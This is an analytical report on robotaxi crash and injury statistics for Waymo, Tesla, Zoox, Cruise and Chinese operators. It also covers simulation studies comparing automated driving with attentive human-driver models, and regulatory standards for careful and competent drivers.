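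The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those (81%) caused only property damage. Among the 33 crashes with passengers in the car, the share was 55%. If crashes with empty cars had caused possible injuries as often as those with passengers, the number of possible-injury crashes would have risen from 21 to about 29. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would shrink its reduction compared with the benchmark from 81% to about 74%. By this estimate, empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction. They also can't explain why Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes when the benchmark predicts 93.

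Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make crashes deadlier. Waymo requires belts, but in 5 of the 33 occupied cars at least one person wasn't wearing one.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that Waymo's safety claims leave out how much help its cars get from people. Zipper describes remote workers who monitor the cars and occasionally take the controls. Waymo says these workers only give the car information, and Kusano and colleagues describe the service as having no human driver, either in the car or operating it remotely. The auditing firm TÜV SÜD concluded that the remote assistance program follows industry best practice, but the journalist Junko Yoshida points out that the public still doesn't know how many remote workers there are per car.

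The crash comparison is valid even with remote help, because passengers get the same service whoever provides it. But if the low crash rate depends on having a certain number of remote staff per car, the rate could rise if the fleet grows faster than the staff. Publishing how often the cars need remote help would show whether this is a real risk.

### Deaths and extra driving

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Zipper a simple calculation by which Waymo's cars would be deadlier than human drivers. By then Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, or one death per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death.

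The Argument explains that the comparison is mistaken because the human figure counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Counted the same way as Waymo's vehicles, human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, so Waymo was slightly better than average. Koopman prefers to split each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.14 of a death for a seven-vehicle crash and 0.33 for a three-vehicle one. That is 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 270 million.

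Two crashes are too few for any of these methods to give a clear answer, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. But Zipper is wrong to infer from this that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash. There was already ample data on Waymo's crashes, and only the effect on deaths was uncertain.

Zipper's last objection is that cheap and pleasant robotaxis may lead to more driving, which could increase crashes even if Waymo's cars are safer. If automated cars crashed 20% less often per mile but increased driving by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but the right threshold depends on how much human driving its cars replace. Each Waymo mile has about 18% as many injury crashes as a human mile, so the service prevents injury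 crashes overall if every 100 miles it drives replace more than 18 miles of human driving. With half of its miles driven empty, more than 36% of passenger miles must replace human driving. Rides that replace an Uber or a drive home count towards this, but those that replace a train journey or a walk don't. Waymo publishes no figures on what its passengers would otherwise have done.

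## What is known about the other robotaxi operators?

Waymo's result doesn't apply to other fleets, because a crash rate describes one company's software, sensors and staff on the streets where its cars drive. No other operator has published enough data to show a similar reduction. Tesla comes closest, with few reported injuries involving its driverless cars, but those cars have driven only about 1% as far as Waymo's. A popular claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four to eight times as often as people is based on a bad comparison. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Zoox or the Chinese services.

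| Operator | Public crash records | Public miles | Rate that outsiders can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Robotaxi | Federal reports, with written accounts since May 2026 | Weekly driverless miles since October 2026 | All reported contacts |
| Zoox | Federal reports with written accounts | Little beyond California test miles | None |
| Cruise (closed) | Federal and Californian reports | Company totals up to 2023 | All contacts, from company figures |
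| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No public file | Company totals | None |

### The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four to eight times as often

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. By mid-January 2026 the cars had been in 14 reported crashes. Electrek calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, according to *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares that rate with two figures for human drivers. The robotaxis crashed four times as often as the human rate in Tesla's safety report, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and more than eight times as often as a rate attributed to NHTSA, one crash per 500,000 miles.

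Chance doesn't explain the gap. The 95% Poisson limits for a count of 14 are 7.7 and 23.5, so the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest of these rates is more than twice one per 229,000. The problem with the comparison is the human figures.

The 500,000-mile figure counts crashes, but the right unit here is crashed vehicles. The national rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one per 300,000 miles. Tesla's 14 crashes come to 17.5 per million miles, so using the right unit lowers Tesla's rate from almost nine times the national rate to a little over five times.

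The 14 crashes also include very minor contacts. Gioino lists two Teslas that reversed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph, too gently to count in Tesla's own minor-collision figure. TechSpot allowed for unreported crashes by using a human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, or about 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles. That is the bottom of the range Scanlon and colleagues give for any contact, 8.9 to 19.8. The robotaxis' rate of 17.5 falls inside that range, so it could be about double the human rate or slightly below it.

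The mileage is uncertain too. Electrek extrapolated it from the paid miles Tesla had disclosed, but robotaxis also crash while driving empty between rides. If the cars drove one unpaid mile for every paid one, their true crash rate was half as high. The estimate could instead be too low. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) charts a single total of paid miles, and its list of service areas includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver supervises a Level 2 system. If the 800,000 miles include any from California, the true Austin rate was higher than the estimate. And if the monitors prevented some crashes, the rate understates how often the cars would crash without them.

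In January, Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* used nine crashes. TechSpot put the same nine at one per 55,000 miles and called that nearly an order of magnitude worse than people. The ratios in the headlines were three, four, eight and nearly ten, although the crash rate was almost the same, because the human figures differed.

### Tesla's driverless crashes up to September 2026

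Tesla began taking the safety monitors out of its cars on January 22, 2026. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal file between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The 24 crashes without a monitor happened over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million miles, with an interval from 8 to 18.

Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have fallen, although Motorhead sees a deterioration because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Miles grew faster than crashes. Tesla passed 1 million driverless miles on about September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), which means roughly 18 crashes in the first million miles and 6 over nearly as many miles after that. Chance alone would split 24 crashes that unevenly only about 2% of the time. Late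 reports could still raise September's count, so the improvement is tentative, but the figures don't support a deterioration.

Waymo's federal reports allow a rough comparison. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 contacts of any size in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate is 1.6 times that, with an interval from about 1.1 to 2.4. The real gap is probably wider, because Waymo had to report every contact at the time, while Tesla's driverless cars have operated only under the 2025 rules, which exempt low-damage hits by other drivers. But the two fleets drove in different years and mostly in different cities.

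Tesla and Waymo can be compared like for like in Austin, where both run driverless cars. Researchers would take both companies' crash reports for the same months and merge the duplicates. With the company names hidden, they would count the crashes that meet the IIHS test (would a reasonable person have called the police?), then divide by all driverless miles, paid or unpaid. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives 438,000 driverless Tesla miles in Austin in the week to October 18, and a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo there in the spring. At that mileage and its overall crash rate in the IIHS study, Waymo would have about 7 police-reportable crashes a quarter. If Tesla had twice as many, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant after one quarter but would be after a year.

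The comparison with human drivers is also unclear. IIHS judged 17% of Waymo's driverless contacts to be police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, about 4 of its 24 crashes would be police-reportable, or 2 per million miles, against 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval runs from 0.5 to 5 per million miles, so Tesla's cars could have such crashes much less often than human drivers or somewhat more often.

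### What Tesla says about injuries

In July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A clean record over that distance means little, because human drivers would have had only about one injury crash. Dow objected that government documents contained at least 17 incidents by May, but those crashes happened with safety monitors aboard, so they don't contradict Tesla's claim.

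Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report in October. According to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the fleet had covered 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) by October 18 with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla expected human drivers to have 9 injury crashes and 4 airbag crashes over the same distance. If the reported counts and the benchmarks are right, this is evidence that the fleet has fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Drivers who averaged 9 injury crashes over that distance would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none, and drivers who averaged 4 airbag crashes would have about a 2% chance.

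The federal reports contradict the first zero, at least on a broad definition of injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one of these reports, from Dallas in September 2026. A driverless Model Y drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later said they had sought medical care. Waymo counts every alleged injury, so by Waymo's rule Tesla would have at least one injury crash. A 5 mph crash in Austin may be a second. Loynds (2026), *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says it led to hospital treatment, but it isn't clear whether a human was supervising the car.

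Two injury crashes against an expected nine would still be a significant reduction, since the upper limit for a count of 2 is 7.2. But nine may be too high. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that the service is often limited to outlying areas, where people may crash less than in a city as a whole. If human drivers on those streets would have had only five injury crashes, Tesla's two wouldn't be clearly better. Injury counts can also rise later. Tesla first filed a July 2025 crash with an SUV as property damage only, then updated the report to show that someone had gone to hospital.

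Tesla's fleet hasn't driven far enough to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The human rate in Waymo's benchmark is about 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Tesla would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one to rule out that rate by the one-sided test that RAND used. Its best week so far, across all cities, was 558,000 miles, and at that pace it would reach 14 million around March 2027.

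### Remote drivers and the Cybercab

By Motorhead's count, a remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's 43 crashes, and in four of those the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes one in which a Model Y got stuck on a dead-end street, and the operator who was helping drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

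Electrek adds that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because the reports include only crashes. The number of collisions per intervention would be more useful, but Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its staff have never driven its cars remotely. Its one tool for moving a stuck car, at 2 mph, had been used only in training.

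These crashes count towards the service's crash rate but not against the software's driving, though needing help is also a weakness. Electrek accepts that other drivers caused most of the crashes Tesla had reported by May.

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, has no steering wheel or pedals. It began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and that day NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Loynds counts eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, four involving the driverless version and four involving cars with steering wheels and human supervisors. Crash rates can't be calculated from these counts without separate mileage for the two versions.

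### Zoox

Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. Its taxi has no steering wheel. Motorhead reports that Zoox can now charge for driverless rides in California.

Zoox files full written accounts of its crashes with NHTSA, as do the smaller operators Avride and May Mobility. But nobody outside Zoox can calculate how often its cars crash across the service, because its total mileage isn't public. California's test mileage figures leave out Las Vegas, and Zoox has no equivalent of Waymo's quarterly tables.

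The reports have still been useful for finding faults. In April 2025 a Zoox taxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached from the side and then stopped, because the software had predicted that the car would keep going. A month later in San Francisco, a scooter rider collided with a Zoox taxi and fell beside it. The taxi began to move again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software after each crash.

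### Cruise and the report that left out the dragging

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. It claimed 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than the ride-hail drivers in the study it had helped to fund. That implies a rate for Cruise of about 23 collisions per million miles, which is 1.3 to 2.2 times the rate Scanlon and colleagues estimate for all contacts by human drivers in San Francisco.

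On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first statements to the press and first reports to NHTSA. In meetings with regulators, staff played a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it hadn't seen that part of the video, and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a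 false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The omission wouldn't have changed a crash count, because Cruise reported the collision on time and it would have counted as one serious-injury crash either way. Police and a hospital also had their own records of it. Company reports are therefore fairly reliable for the number of severe crashes, because other people witness them. They are weaker evidence of what the car did, which often only the company's sensors recorded. That matters for studies that classify crashes from the companies' accounts, as IIHS did, especially for minor contacts that leave no police report to check against.

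### Apollo Go and other Chinese services

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese robotaxi service and, by the company's count, has driven well over 100 million driverless kilometres. Baidu said in 2024 that its cars' insurance claim rate was one fourteenth that of human drivers. In late 2025 it reported an average of one airbag deployment per roughly 10 million km, or about 0.16 per million miles.

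How Apollo Go's airbag figure compares with Waymo's depends on whether Baidu counts only the airbags in its own cars or those in any vehicle in the crash. Waymo's own airbags open in about 0.05 crashes per million miles, while an airbag in any vehicle opens in roughly 0.27. Apollo Go's rate could therefore be three times Waymo's or about 40% lower, before any allowance for the differences between Chinese and American streets.

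Outsiders can't settle the question because there are no public crash records or mileage figures by district. Passengers and bystanders have made some incidents public, such as one in August 2025 when an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Outsiders can't tell from such cases how many others went unnoticed.

What the public can learn about Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, depends heavily on local reporting rules. In October 2021, one of its cars hit a road divider in Fremont, California, with no other vehicle involved. The state suspended the company's driverless testing permit, and the company recalled the software in the three affected cars. Public records describe that crash, but there is no comparable public record of the company's much larger operations in Chinese cities.

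Crash rates for human drivers in China are also uncertain, so even a complete list of Apollo Go's crashes would not allow a reliable comparison without better data on human drivers. China's police recorded about 58,000 road deaths in 2016, while the World Health Organization estimated 256,000. If police miss three quarters of deaths, they probably miss an even larger share of injuries, so a benchmark built from their records would make Chinese drivers look far safer than they are.

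## Would an attentive human have avoided the same crash?

In simulations, an attentive human would often have avoided the crash. Waymo simulated 16 emergencies based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. A model of a sober driver watching the road avoided a collision in 10 of them, and Waymo's software avoided 12. But the result depends on how quickly the modelled driver reacts. One of the two driver models in United Nations rules crashed in three situations that real drivers had escaped.

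Crash rates can't answer this question, because nobody records how many miles attentive people drive. Comparing a machine and a person in the same situation avoids that problem and doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Replaying a crash with a different driver

Researchers study this question with counterfactual simulation. They reconstruct a crash or near miss from police reports, photographs, video or a car's data recorder to get everyone's path and speed. Then they replace one driver with the automated system and run the scene again. They also run it with a mathematical model of a human driver in the same place and compare the outcomes.

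When an automated system replaces a human driver in a crash, the result depends on which driver it replaces. Waymo calls the road user who makes the first surprising move the initiator, and the one who must react the responder. If a car turns left across oncoming traffic, its driver is the initiator. Replacing the initiator shows whether the system would make the same mistake, and replacing the responder shows how well it handles someone else's mistake.

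### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". No real driver always meets this standard, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

Reaction time is the hardest thing to model. An influential set of values from 2000 gives drivers about 0.7 seconds to react to an expected event, 1.25 to an unexpected one and 1.5 to a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that fixed values don't work. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the variation between studies. It is also unclear when to start timing. A driver on a main road may see a car approaching from a side street long before there is any reason to brake.

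Engström and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, start the clock when the evidence first contradicts what the driver expects. For a car following another, the procedure is:

1. Write down what the driver expects (the car ahead will keep going) and the surprising alternative (it is braking, and a crash is close).
2. Mark T₁, the first visible evidence for the alternative. Brake lights on an open freeway count, but brake lights in front of a red signal don't, because the driver expects them.
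3. Mark T₂, when the evidence has become unmistakable. In rear-end conflicts, this is when the angle that the car ahead takes up in the driver's view grows by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second.
4. Fit a straight line to many real conflicts: response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁).

The growth rate in step 3 is roughly the car's width times the closing speed, divided by the distance squared. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the rate reaches 0.05 at a distance of √(1.8 × 10 / 0.05), or about 19 metres, which is 1.9 seconds before impact.

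Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.5 (both invented). If the car ahead brakes hard and the evidence builds up in 0.4 seconds, the modelled driver responds after 0.7 seconds. If the evidence takes 2 seconds to build up, the response takes 1.5 seconds. Engström and colleagues fitted their line to crashes and near-crashes recorded by cameras in volunteers' cars. Two people marked each T₁ and T₂, and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.05 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because they chose it partly to make the line fit well.

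Once the response time has passed, the modelled driver brakes, swerves or does both. Braking reaches its maximum of 8.3 m/s² (0.85 g) in just under 0.3 seconds. A swerve aims for a point 4 metres to the side and a little over one second's travel ahead, with sideways acceleration of at most 6.4 m/s². Waymo based both limits on what people did in real emergencies.

Waymo also uses the model as the pass mark in its own testing program. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing *a*, the starting value of the line, is much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. Waymo therefore sets the strictness of the test its own software has to pass.

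### The fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. Waymo chose Chandler because it was already running driverless taxis there. The researchers obtained records for 92 of the crashes, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing that the work was for Waymo. Waymo's software could replace only drivers of cars and light trucks on mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, 52 who initiated a crash and 39 who were responding to another road user.

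Replacing a speeding driver in a simulated crash with a car that keeps to the limit changes the timing, so the two vehicles might miss each other. Waymo therefore shifted its car's starting point so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. The other road user never brakes or swerves, even if the real one did. Both choices make the test harder for the software. Waymo also ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

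The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated each one, and it never needed an emergency manoeuvre. It stopped at the red light, stayed in its lane or waited for a gap, as Waymo designed it to do. This shows that the software doesn't repeat these human mistakes, but it could still make other mistakes.

When the software replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, or 82%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 67% to 91%. In three of the other seven crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind and the outcome did not change. In the remaining four, a vehicle turned left across the car's path, and the software made the crash less severe but did not prevent it. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these four cases, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst.

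Waymo later added a comparison with an attentive driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, makes this comparison for the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's software had to brake or steer urgently.

| Type of crash | Responders replaced | Avoided without urgent action | Urgent cases | Urgent cases Waymo avoided | Urgent cases the attentive model avoided |
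|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 21 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 15 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | 0 | None | – | – |
| All | 39 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Waymo's software avoided two more crashes than the modelled driver, which is a small difference. If the two were equally good, chance would favour Waymo in both of those cases a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are stronger evidence. Waymo's software had the lower estimated risk in all six cases in which either one crashed, which would happen by chance only once in 64 tries. Over the 16 cases, it cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for the modelled driver. The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. The modelled driver hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six crashes.

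These results don't show whether an attentive person would have avoided the original crashes. The modelled driver takes over only after Waymo's software has approached the scene in its own way and at its own speed, so the driver also benefits from the software's caution. That caution alone prevented 20 of the 39 crashes. A simulation that put the attentive driver in the original car, at its original speed, would answer the question more directly, and Scanlon and colleagues suggest this for future work.

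### The UN's competent and careful driver

United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on highways while a person stays ready to take over. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance, and in both the driver can only brake.

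The simpler model has fixed reaction times. As Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe it, a cut-in by a car from the next lane works like this:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without any response.
2. When it goes further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in total.
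3. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² (0.77 g).

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, describes a more defensive driver. This driver brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when the gap starts to look unsafe, and harder, at up to 6 m/s², when a crash is near.

The regulation also has a direct test for cut-ins, set out in the 2021 text on the legal database Lexploria. The system must avoid a collision if the slower car keeps a constant speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if the time to collision is long enough when its wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line. In seconds, with the closing speed v in metres per second, that means more than

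v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The first term is the shortest time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² still prevents a crash, and the 0.35 seconds covers the delay before the brakes take effect.

### One cut-in with numbers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) and a car in the next lane, doing 15 m/s (34 mph), starts to move sideways into its path at 1 m/s. The gap between them closes at 10 m/s, so it shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver starts braking. Braking at a constant 7.6 m/s² would remove the 10 m/s difference in speed over another 10² / (2 × 7.6), or 6.6 metres, and the gradual build-up of the brakes adds 2.9 metres. The modelled driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car leaves its 0.375-metre zone.

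| Gap at that moment | Gap when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3.5 m | Hits the other car 21 mph faster than it is moving |
| 20 m | 8.5 m | Hits it 9 mph faster |
| 25 m | 13.5 m | Slows in time, with 4 m to spare |
| 35 m | 20 m | Waits until the time to collision is 2 seconds, then slows with 10.5 m to spare |

The regulation's formula gives a similar limit here. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, when the wheel is over the line. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, that is a starting gap of about 20 metres.

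Waymo's attentive driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and reaches that rate in less than half the time the UN driver takes to reach 7.6. With Waymo's braking, the UN driver would need a gap of 19 metres instead of 21 to avoid the crash. If that driver also reacted in 0.8 seconds instead of 1.15, the necessary gap would fall to about 15 metres. The 15-metre cut-in that the UN driver could not avoid is therefore just about avoidable for a slightly different human. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also finds, from its own simulations, that the share of collisions a skilled, attentive driver could prevent depends strongly on the driver model.

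### Do the UN models behave like careful people?

Olleja and colleagues tested this on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They left out drivers whom the study's reviewers had marked as distracted. They then replaced each driver's braking in the recording with the UN models' response.

The fixed-time model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. A system could therefore match this "competent and careful" driver and still hit cars that ordinary attentive people avoid. The Fuzzy Safety Model usually braked much earlier than people did, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

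All 38 events were near-crashes, so a model could only match the human drivers' record or do worse. But only 3 of the 685 events the sample was drawn from were crashes, so leaving crashes out probably made little difference. The sample also covers only cut-ins and excludes drivers who steered around the other car.

Newer research also casts doubt on using one reaction time for every conflict. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) combines simulator and real driving data and finds that people facing an oncoming car often wait before responding because they can't yet tell whether it will move back. A model that assumes a fixed reaction time from the moment the oncoming car appears would therefore be wrong about when they respond. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tries to explain human responses across different conflicts with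 a single model, and its simulation data are public.

### Careful and competent drivers in law

British courts already judge human drivers by whether they are careful and competent. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

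The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather, and not shifting risk onto any group of road users. The consultation ran until September 9, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

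The draft has no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The government argues that early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, that local collision records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It will instead look for careful and competent behaviour in simulation, on test tracks and on the road.

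The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered two alternatives, a driver who never causes a crash and a driver who is safer than average. The government chose the careful and competent standard, which sits between the two, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and because a higher standard could delay the technology and its benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

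The tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to represent British drivers who are sober, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places. Waymo's published crash rates wouldn't meet this test, because they compare its cars with all American drivers in the same areas. A British version of Waymo's model of an attentive driver might meet it. But the draft gives no reaction time or braking force, so how good a careful driver is will be argued in individual applications.

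Other regulators are trying to define the standard. The Dutch authority RDW is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The EU has its own rules for fully automated vehicles and relies on Regulation 157 for other automated ones, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The UN has drafted a broader regulation that would require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and companies to present a structured safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. In June 2026 the British government expected the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

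### What a simulated crash leaves out

The choice of cases can determine the result. Suppose people and machines face the same 1,000 dangerous situations and each crash in 10 of them, with no overlap. Researchers who reconstruct the 10 human crashes will find that the machine avoids every one, although it crashes as often as people do. The Chandler study has this bias because it includes only cases in which a human crashed, while Olleja's near-crashes have the opposite bias because the human avoided a crash in all of them. A fair test would sample dangerous situations regardless of how they ended.

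The comparison of Waymo's software with the attentive model avoids some of this problem, because neither was driving in the original crash. But it covers only situations that human drivers got into. A machine may stop where nobody expects it to, or misread an object that a person would recognise. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that simulating human crashes can't reveal all of these failures, and Waymo uses other tests to look for them.

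Other people would also behave differently if one driver changed. Someone who misjudges a speeding car's speed and turns left in front of it might not turn in front of a car doing 40 mph. In the Chandler simulations they turn anyway, which biases the results against the software. Missing traffic can bias the results in the software's favor. Police reports rarely describe the surrounding traffic, so most of the simulated roads are nearly empty, and a swerve that succeeds there might have hit another car on the real road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a method that generates crashes in which the simulated people notice danger and brake at realistic times. This could make the other road users more realistic, although the paper tests how realistic the crashes are, not how safe any company's cars are.

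The reconstructions are uncertain too. Waymo simulated a single version of each crash, and in some of those its software avoided, a small change in speed or position could have caused a collision. Running each case hundreds of times with slightly different values would show how many outcomes change.

Finally, outsiders can't repeat the Chandler simulations, because they would need Waymo's software, maps and simulator. The simulator reproduces typical sensor performance, not rare failures, and Waymo itself checked how well it matches the real sensors. In the later study, Waymo assumed that every part of its system ran nearly as slowly as it ever does, which makes the software's results look worse, but readers have to trust Waymo on the rest. The UN driver models, by contrast, are available in open-source form, so Olleja and colleagues could test them, and they found that one brakes too late.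 Regulators could get a similar check on Waymo by having an independent laboratory choose the conflicts and run the company's software on them.

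## Can a vehicle crash less often and still be unsafe?

Yes. A crash rate is an average over all of a fleet's driving, so it can be low even if the cars repeatedly do something dangerous in one uncommon situation. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but school districts have recorded 25 cases of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo said in January 2026 that no such incident had involved a collision, so these incidents would not have affected its crash rate. A low rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total, because robotaxis may add miles as well as replace human-driven ones.

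### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped but did not stay stopped. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

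NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's school bus incidents in October 2025. Waymo finished updating its software on November 17 and filed a recall in December, saying its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), though the total isn't public.

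The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Austin's reports began with the 2025 school year, so they cover about three school months before the update and nine after it. If the update had halved monthly incidents, 60% of them would still have come afterwards. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and this one didn't. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

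A software update may not be enough, because remote staff can also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car prompted its remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

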